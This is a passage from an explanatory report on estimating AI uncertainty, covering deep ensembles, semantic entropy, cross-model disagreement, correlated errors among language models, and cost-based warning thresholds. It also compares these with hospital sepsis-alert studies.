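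These results cover only standard ensembles of one family of networks, and they don't contradict the results on images. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network beat the constant forecast on the traffic data, with a loss of 1.32, so useful uncertainty estimates are possible there. But a developer can't rely on results from photographs to conclude that ensembles will work on her type of model. She has to measure whether the members disagree, and whether they disagree more where they are wrong.

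### What the spread of an ensemble estimates

Researchers used ensembles for years without much theory to explain why the spread of the members' answers should measure uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a partial explanation. For a choice between two answers and a large training set, the ideal measure of model uncertainty is approximately

V / [2p(1 − p)],

where p is the true probability of one answer and V is how much the predicted probability would vary if the developer had collected a different training set of the same size. If predictions vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, V is 0.0025. The model uncertainty is then 0.005 when p is 50% and 0.026 when p is 95%, using natural logarithms. The same variation counts five times as much in the second case, because more data could remove doubt about an answer that is nearly certain.

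A developer can estimate this quantity by training networks on reweighted versions of the training data. Most of it comes from randomness in training, so the spread of a deep ensemble's predictions approximates it fairly well, which helps explain why ensembles work on familiar data. The mathematics assumes that some setting of the network's weights would give the true probabilities. That assumption is hardest to defend for unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has checked the network's predictions on them.

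Good calibration and caution about unfamiliar inputs can even pull in different directions, as Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, show with a simple estimate. Suppose s out of N recorded patients took a combination of medicines safely. An estimate of the chance that it is safe is

(s + α) / (N + 2α),

where α sets how strongly the estimate leans towards 50% before any data arrive. With α = 0, the estimate is unbiased, but a single patient who had no problems would put the chance at 100%. With α = 1, it would be 67%, which is much more sensible after one case. After 100 patients without problems, it would be 99%, so the choice of α hardly matters any more. A calibration test consists mostly of familiar cases, so it does little to reward caution about rare ones.

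Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three artificial datasets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the four deep-learning methods, which included two kinds of ensemble, consistently gave higher uncertainty estimates far from the training data. They warn against generalising from so few datasets, but their results show that a method can pass a calibration test and still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs.

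### Single-model detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also detect unfamiliar inputs with a single network, by measuring how far each input is from the training data rather than how much ensemble members disagree. A nearest-neighbour detector calculates the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and those of the closest training images, and treats the image as unfamiliar if that distance is large.

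Ray compared several such detectors with an ensemble of five networks. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers, random noise, and objects from 50 CIFAR-100 classes that do not appear in CIFAR-10. Ray also built a new detector that combines distance with two other signals and learns from examples of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for each.

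| Method | House numbers | Other objects | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's confidence | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's detector | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Ray's detector, trained without house numbers | 0.922 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.938 |

The nearest-neighbour detector beat the ensemble on average, but only because of the random-noise set. On the other two sets, which are closer to what a real system might encounter, the ensemble was ahead by about three points. The ensemble was worse than even a single network at recognising noise, which is odd because ensembles are supposed to become less certain far from familiar data. Ray scored the ensemble only by how much its members disagreed, so it would also have missed images on which every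 member was equally unsure.

Ray's own detector did best on all three sets, but it had been trained on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of image in the test. Ray used different house-number images for training and testing, so the detector had not simply memorised them, but it had already learned what house numbers look like. Without house numbers in its training, its lead over the ensemble on other objects shrinks from three points to little more than one. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent would be a developer who already has examples of the strange questions users will ask.

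Another weakness of the comparison is that the nearest-neighbour detector relied on a single network that was probably unusually poor. That network classified only 87.1% of ordinary test images correctly, while the ensemble reached 95.3%, and combining five similar networks rarely removes nearly two thirds of the errors. The detector might have done better with a stronger network.

Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey covers a wider range of work, and they reach a similar conclusion. They call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty and say that separately trained networks give the strongest estimates. But for detecting unfamiliar inputs, they also give a top-tier rating to several methods that run a single network once and measure distance or density among its internal features. These methods need much less computation, so an ensemble is hard to justify if detecting unfamiliar inputs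 is the only task.

Other single-network methods try to estimate uncertainty more broadly. In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) train one network to produce a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, as if one advocate argued for each answer. They report state-of-the-art results on several tasks, but also cite recent work questioning whether a network can learn meaningful model uncertainty from ordinary training labels, which give one right answer per example and no probabilities.

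A detector of unfamiliar inputs also has a different purpose from an ensemble. If the woman asks about a medicine that reached the market last month, a distance measure could flag her question even if every member of an ensemble gave the same wrong answer. If she asks about a common medicine and the model has learned something false about it, the detector does not flag the question because it looks familiar. Disagreement among the ensemble's members could still reveal that error if some of them learned the right answer.

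## Can several language models catch one another's errors?

A developer can ask one language model the same question several times, or ask several different models, and compare the answers. If one model's answers vary, it probably can't answer the question reliably, but repetition cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. A different model may contradict that error, unless it makes the same one, and recent measurements suggest that models share many errors.

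### Asking one model repeatedly

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so its replies to the same question can differ. The simplest way to use this variation is self-consistency, in which the developer samples several replies and takes the most common answer. The share of replies that agree with that answer can serve as a confidence figure. Agreement is easy to count for numbers and multiple-choice answers, but free-text replies rarely match word for word.

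Semantic entropy gets around this by counting meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in four steps:

1. They sample ten replies to the same question from one model.
2. They sort the replies into groups with the same meaning. Two replies belong together if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
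3. They estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the replies in it. If a company hides these, the share of replies in each group works about as well.
4. They calculate the entropy of these probabilities, as for a choice between fixed answers.

Suppose the chatbot gives ten differently worded replies to the question about the painkiller. Seven mean that the combination is safe, two recommend taking the tablets hours apart, and one warns against the combination. The probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. A program that compared only the wording would calculate 3.32 bits. It would calculate the same value if all ten replies meant "safe", although the semantic entropy would then be zero.

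Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, with subjects including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Its average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on questions with known answers. The classifier did worse when the new questions came from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, so developers can use it without an answer key.

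Long replies need an extra step, because a model may mention different facts each time it answers. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This method also detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

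The grouping can go wrong when some replies give more detail than others. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some replies and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and marked a correct answer as doubtful. The same could happen with a medical chatbot that mentioned a tablet's strength in only some of its replies.

More seriously, semantic entropy detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception in its training data. If the chatbot replies ten times out of ten that a dangerous combination is safe, the semantic entropy is zero.

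### Using a second model as a check

Disagreement between models can reveal some of these repeated errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks that require long answers. They compared how similar a model's replies were to one another with how similar they were to other models' replies. For example, similarities of 0.95 and 0.60 give a gap of 0.35, which is a sign of model uncertainty. They found that when a single model's replies were consistent, models disagreed more on wrong answers. Adding the gap to a measure of self-consistency ranked errors better than self-consistency alone.

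*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares semantic entropy with several ways of using a second model to detect the first model's errors. The tests used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA (trivia, with and without a source text) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
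|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten replies from the first model | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model says whether the answer is true | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

On trivia questions without a source text, semantic entropy did about as well as in the original study and slightly better than a second model's answer. It was much weaker on MMLU, partly because its main advantage is ignoring differences in wording, and multiple-choice answers have few of them.

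The simplest comparison, checking whether a second model gives a different answer, was the best signal on three of the four tests. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers the signal flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. An AUROC of 0.756 could mean that the signal flags 80% of the wrong answers and 29% of the right ones.

Asking the second model whether the first model's answer was true worked little better than guessing on most of the tests. A developer who adds a second model should therefore have it answer the original question instead, at least if it is as small as the models in this study, which had at most 8 billion parameters.

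Cross-model perplexity needs less computation, because the second model only reads the first model's answer and does not write its own. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives them the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

cross-model perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T).

If the second model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.4. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, because the second model rates a different word as more likely there, the perplexity is 6.3. One unlikely word can therefore raise the perplexity of a short answer a good deal. This also happens when the first model is right but uses an unusual phrase. The developer also needs access to the second model's token probabilities, which many companies hide.

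These results probably overstate how well two equally good models can check each other. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, and the table covers only pairs with a gap of more than 5 percentage points. In one of the mathematics pairs, the first model was right 37% of the time and the second 90%. A developer who had both could just show users the second model's answers. Comparing the two would mostly help save money, since the developer could run the cheaper model first and pass only doubtful questions to the better one.

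The effect of the accuracy gap depended on the task. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity worked as well for pairs with a small gap as for pairs with a large one, and some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that on this task, variety in training matters more than greater ability. On trivia questions with a source text, pairs with a large gap reached an AUROC of 0.78, while pairs with a small gap reached only 0.59. One pair with a gap of one percentage point had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, although the first model's own token entropy reached 0.847. It is therefore better to add a second model to repeated sampling than to replace repeated sampling with it.

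### How often models make the same mistake

The number of errors a second model can catch depends on how often it gets the same questions wrong and how often it then gives the same wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot gets 100 questions wrong. If a second model also gets 60 of them wrong, and gives the same answer as the chatbot on 36 of those, it contradicts the chatbot on the other 64 questions. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers are always the same, so the second model would contradict the chatbot only on the 40 questions it got right.

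*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
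|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because models with little else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option. Whatever the cause, a developer can't catch an error by comparing models that both make it.

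More accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to about 74%. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. This is a problem for ensembles because better models make fewer errors but are also less likely to contradict each other when both are wrong.

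A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Shared errors also matter when language models grade other models' answers, because a grader tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The graders in this study therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

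Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is an average over questions, so it may not be directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures for pairs of models. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair because they referred to a document the models had not received or to a court ruling from after their training.

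Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models grouped together, and Claude Opus was more similar to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Some of this similarity is inevitable, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. The result is still consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that choosing the best model from each company is not enough to make the errors independent.

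### The effective number of models

For numerical answers, a simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If each of M models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then

variance of the average error = (σ²/M) × [1 + (M − 1)r].

With independent errors, r is zero and the variance is σ²/M. An ensemble of M correlated models is therefore worth only

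M_eff = M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

independent ones. The next table gives this effective number for several correlations.

| Correlation r | 5 models | 15 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured these correlations with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee conference participants drank. They had 15 models answer 529 problems about 350 times each, and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

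The average errors of two different models on the same problem had a correlation of 0.83, but a few problems with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.67 on measures that give less weight to extremes. At r = 0.65, 15 models are equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more models could not raise this number above 1/0.65, which is also about 1.5.

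Repeated answers from one model were even more alike, with a correlation of about 0.91. Averaging 30 of them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had shared no bias on each problem, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that sampling and voting does improve accuracy on reasoning tasks with discrete answers.

The correlation alone does not show why the models' errors are related. The models may have learned from similar texts, the problems may be misleading, or the answer key may be wrong. Errors in the key are probably not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of problems with suspicious answers made little difference. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and ran without their extended reasoning modes, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

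Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found similarly high correlations among larger commercial models on a very different task. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. After they controlled for the human mark, the models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78. By the formula, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.76 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

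All three models marked weak work too high and strong work too low. In the main test, they erred in the same direction on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks was no more accurate than using the best single model at each university. The models agreed with one another most at the university where they agreed least with the human markers.

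Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes by the human markers. Each assignment had only one official mark, and earlier studies found correlations between human markers ranging from 0.47 to 0.93. If a marker was unusually harsh, all three models would appear too generous even if they had judged the work correctly. The true correlation between the models' errors may therefore be lower than 0.74, though Corsi and colleagues' data cannot show by how much.

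### A failed vote can still reveal an error

An ensemble can help flag doubtful answers even when it can't improve answers. A majority vote corrects an error only if enough models are right, but a single model that gives a different answer is enough to raise doubt.

On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model was right only about 75% of the time, so Manrique and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that voting does not help. Voting would help a developer who doesn't know which model is best, though one who does know would do better to use that model alone.

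At least one model was right on 300 of the 305 questions, and all 15 were right on 95. We can use these totals to work out what would happen if a developer showed users Gemini's answers and flagged any that another model contradicted.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 276 | 181 | 95 |
| Wrong | 29 | 24 to 29 | 0 to 5 |

The flag would catch at least 24 of Gemini's 29 errors, so the other models do not share most of them. Answers without a flag would be right at least 95% of the time. However, the flag would also appear on 181 right answers. A lawyer who checked all of the roughly 205 flagged answers would find at least 24 errors, compared with about 20 if she checked the same number at random. In this form, the flag is hardly worth running 14 extra models.

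Many of the needless flags probably come from the weaker models, two of which were wrong on more than 40% of the questions. The developer could leave those out or flag only answers that several models contradict. Either change would reduce needless flags but also miss some errors that only one model had caught.

The models should answer before they see one another's replies. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five copies of the same model compare answers and revise them over two further rounds. The spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the errors the copies shared on each problem hardly changed. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies finished with exactly the same number on at least half the problems. An ensemble that has discussed a question can therefore look certain without having become more accurate, because the discussion removes the disagreement that the developer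 wanted to measure.

A developer can also increase disagreement by making the sampling more random, which doesn't change the information the models have about the question. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled in four models, but the error of the team's average changed by about 1% at most.

### Choosing models that err differently

If shared errors are the problem, the developer could choose members that make fewer of them. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study this choice for yes-or-no questions. They assume that every question has a hidden difficulty that affects all models, and use a correlation ρ to express how strongly it does so. If all models have accuracy α and any two have the same correlation, the error rate of an ensemble cannot fall below

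Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

however many members it has and however well the developer combines them. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

For models that are right 80% of the time, this minimum is about 17% with a correlation of 0.75 and about 10% with a correlation of 0.45. When Turkmen and colleagues gave 12 models medical exam questions, they found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. Choosing models from different families could therefore lower the minimum considerably.

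Their selection method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. For the medical questions, it chose two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families. This ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, slightly lower than the best single model's rate of about 16.9%. An ensemble of the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, which was no improvement on the best single model.

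Choosing models mainly for diversity worked less well. A method that penalised models for giving similar answers soon added a model that was right on only 66.8% of the questions, and the ensemble's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that the error of their five-model ensembles depended almost entirely on the members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. None of their 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than an ensemble of copies of the most accurate model.

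The selection method also requires questions whose correct answers are already known. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 of their 8,366 yes-or-no questions (80%) to estimate how the models' errors were related. A developer with that many checked answers to real users' questions could measure calibration directly and might not need a fallback.

Without an answer key, the developer can only follow a rule of thumb, such as combining a few strong models from different families. Results from Kim and colleagues and from Turkmen and colleagues support this rule, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs, so the benefit may depend on the task. These studies measured the accuracy of the combined answer. Gorbett and Jana leave open how to choose a second model that is good at exposing the first one's errors.

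Manrique and colleagues expect better models and answers based on authoritative sources to help more than consensus. This seems plausible for errors that models learned from similar training texts. For the question about the painkiller, a model that looks up both medicines in a current drug database might expose more errors than a fifth model that relies only on its training.

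## When should an output carry a warning?

An ensemble gives the developer a score for each output, but the developer still has to decide what the user sees. Suppose four of five models reply that the painkiller is safe to take with the woman's tablets and one replies that it is not. The developer could show the majority's answer with the usual disclaimer, add a specific warning, make the woman confirm that she has read it, or withhold the answer.

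### Four ways to intervene

The table lists the options from the least to the most intrusive.

| Option | What the user gets | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Every answer, always with the same notice | Nothing |
| Output-specific warning | Every answer, with a notice on doubtful ones | A score and a threshold |
| Request for confirmation | Doubtful answers only after an extra step | A score, a threshold and a step that the user can carry out |
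| Abstention | No answer in doubtful cases | A score, a threshold and someone to take over the case |

Only the standing disclaimer needs no score, and it looks the same beside good and bad answers. With the other three options, mistakes in the score do more harm as the intervention gets stronger. A needless notice takes a few seconds to read. A needless request for confirmation interrupts the user. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a hospital system with this kind of interruption, in which doctors had to enter a password to override an alert. Needless abstention deprives the user of a correct answer.

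The developer also has to plan what happens after the score marks an output as doubtful. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI systems, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) accept conflicting outputs from several models as a sign of unreliability. But they require developers to specify a response, such as handing control to the user, for each kind of problem they want to detect, and to justify the threshold that triggers that response.

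### A threshold based on costs

The system warns when an output's score is at or above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold leads to fewer misses, which are wrong outputs without a warning, but more false alarms, which are warnings on correct outputs.

If the developer knows the probability p that an output is wrong, she can derive the best threshold from the costs of these two mistakes:

- Without a warning, the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss).
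- With a warning, the expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

She should therefore warn when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm),

which is the same as

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing an error is six times as bad as a false alarm, an output should carry a warning whenever its probability of error is above 1/7, or about 14%. The rule assumes that a warning on a wrong answer prevents the harm, which is true only if the user acts on it.

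*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Chow with deriving a rule of this kind in 1970, which gives the optimal tradeoff between errors and the penalty for rejecting a case. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, describe a similar rule for medical AI. The penalty is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one, and α for abstaining, whether or not the prediction would have been right. If a prediction has probability p of being wrong, its expected penalty is p, so the system should abstain when p is greater than α.

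Both rules need a calibrated probability, which the developer lacks. The imaginary chatbot with 200 answers was right in 78 of the 100 answers it gave with 90% confidence. Its stated confidence implies that the probability of error, p, is 10%, so it would not warn at a threshold of 14%, but the real probability is 22%, so it should. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 6, leaving these 100 answers without a warning does 22 × 6 = 132 units of harm, while warning on all of them would do 78.

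A disagreement score is even harder to use this way because it is not a probability. The developer can't compare a disagreement of 0.65 bits with a threshold of 14% until she has measured how often answers with that much disagreement are wrong.

She may not know the costs either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the right cost for abstaining is hard to specify, and favors fixing the share of cases the system must answer.

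### Flagging the riskiest share

Fixing the share of answers to flag also avoids the need for calibration. Suppose a pharmacist has time to review 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers each day. The developer sorts the answers by uncertainty score and sends her the 50 with the highest scores. If the answers have to go out immediately, the developer can instead set a threshold at the value that 5% of last week's scores exceeded. Neither method requires the developer to know any right answers.

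This method needs only a useful ranking, because doubling or squaring every score leaves the same 50 answers at the top. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the general point that how well a thresholded score performs depends on how well it ranks inputs by their likelihood of being correct.

So improving calibration may not improve the warnings. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove that if a correction preserves the order of the scores, the system accepts the same outputs whenever it accepts the same share of them. Other corrections can make the warnings worse. If the developer replaces every stated confidence between 85% and 95% with 78%, the figures become better calibrated, but she can no longer tell which of these answers are the most doubtful.

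Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made predictions on CIFAR-100 photographs much better calibrated but hardly improved the choice of which ones to accept. Ensembles of five networks improved that choice more than any other method they tested, because averaging changes the ranking of the predictions. This is a stronger argument for the ensemble fallback than better calibration is, although the evidence comes from image classifiers.

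A ranking still needs some evidence. A pharmacist could grade 100 answers with high scores and 100 with low scores. If 30 of the high-scoring answers are wrong but only 5 of the low-scoring ones are, the score is clearly useful. This test needs 200 graded answers, far fewer than the thousands a full calibration test can require.

The main weakness of a fixed share is that it doesn't change with the number of wrong answers. If an update to the chatbot raises daily errors from 50 to 200, the pharmacist still receives 50 answers, and at least 150 errors reach users without a warning. A fixed threshold on the score would raise more warnings if the scores rose with the errors. A sensible compromise is to review a fixed share but also track how many scores exceed last month's threshold.

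Kompa and colleagues say that a rule from either the cost-based or the fixed-share approach can be converted into a rule from the other. This is true in principle, because a decision to review 50 answers implies a ratio between the costs of misses and false alarms. But without calibrated probabilities, the developer can't work out what that ratio is.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers evaluate a ranking by progressively withholding the most doubtful answers and measuring the error rate among the rest. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

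Suppose the chatbot gives ten answers, and the developer sorts them from least to most doubtful. The fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

| Coverage | Risk with this ranking | Risk with a perfect ranking | Average risk with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% | 30% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A perfect ranking would let the chatbot answer 70% of the questions without an error, but this one lets it answer only 40%. A random ranking reduces the number of answers without making them more reliable.

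To summarise the curve in one number, researchers often use the area under it,

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for coverage c from 0 to 1,

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. A lower area is better. But a model that is nearly always right gets a low area even if its ranking is poor, so Rabanser and Papernot measure the distance from the perfect ranking instead. A developer who already knows how many cases her reviewers can handle may care about only one point on the curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for instance, reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

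Comparing systems that answer different shares of questions can be misleading. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of one model that answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, and another that answers 80% and is right on 90%. Of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and just under 5% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

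Like a calibration figure, the curve describes only the kind of questions the developer tested. Rabanser and Papernot repeated their measurements on distorted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital. Results fell further below those of a perfect ranking as the images differed more from the training data. They conclude that developers who rely on abstention also need either rankings that stay reliable when the data differs from the training data or a separate method for detecting that difference.

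### Rare errors and false alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

- Of the 50 wrong answers, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 right answers, it flags 95.
- It therefore raises 135 warnings, of which 40 (30%) are right.
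- The other 865 answers have no warning, and 10 of them (1.2%) are wrong.

The next table repeats the calculation with the same detector for chatbots that make more or fewer errors.

| Wrong answers | Warnings | Warnings that are right | Answers without a warning | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 160 (67%) | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
| 5% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 1% | 107 | 8 (7%) | 893 | 2 (0.2%) |

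In general, if b is the share of answers that are wrong, t the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags, then

share of warnings that are right = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f].

When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the number of warnings falls only from 135 to 107, because most of them were already on correct answers. A developer who switches to a better model can therefore make her warnings less credible. To keep 30% of the warnings justified, the detector would have to flag only about 1.9% of correct answers instead of 10%.

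That would be difficult, because the detector in the example already has an AUROC of 0.85 (the average of 80% and 90%), higher than most of the language model signals that Gorbett and Jana compared. In the Colombian law test, where the best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, only 12% to 14% of the flags raised by disagreement among 15 models were right.

Whether such warnings are worthwhile again depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. At an error rate of 5%, the detector prevents 40 misses but raises 95 false alarms, so a miss has to be at least 2.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 1%, it prevents 8 misses but raises 99 false alarms, and the ratio has to be at least 12.4. Missing a dangerous drug combination may be that much worse than a false alarm, but missing a wrong opening time at the pharmacy probably isn't.

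### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have long experience with this problem. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program in electronic patient records that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same arithmetic applies to its alerts, although they flag patients at risk rather than doubtful AI outputs.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold the manufacturer recommended for a first evaluation, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others. Only 14.5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so there were about six false alarms for every correct one.

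That figure counts each hospital stay once, but the model makes new predictions throughout the stay. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the individual predictions, only 4% of the alerts were right. A chatbot developer also has to choose whether to evaluate warnings by conversation or by answer, since one long conversation can contain dozens of answers and each could carry its own warning.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same version across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

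| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | Others flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, even though every site had adapted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms than it expected. A developer who copied a disagreement threshold from a published test would probably face the same risk.

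Hospitals often mute alerts for a few hours after the first one, but the two studies differ on how well this works. Wong and colleagues recommend muting alerts for eight hours, which they found greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that were closer to the actual onset of sepsis. Their study used a version that had not been adapted to the hospitals, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere, but a developer should test muting before relying on it.

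### Alarm fatigue

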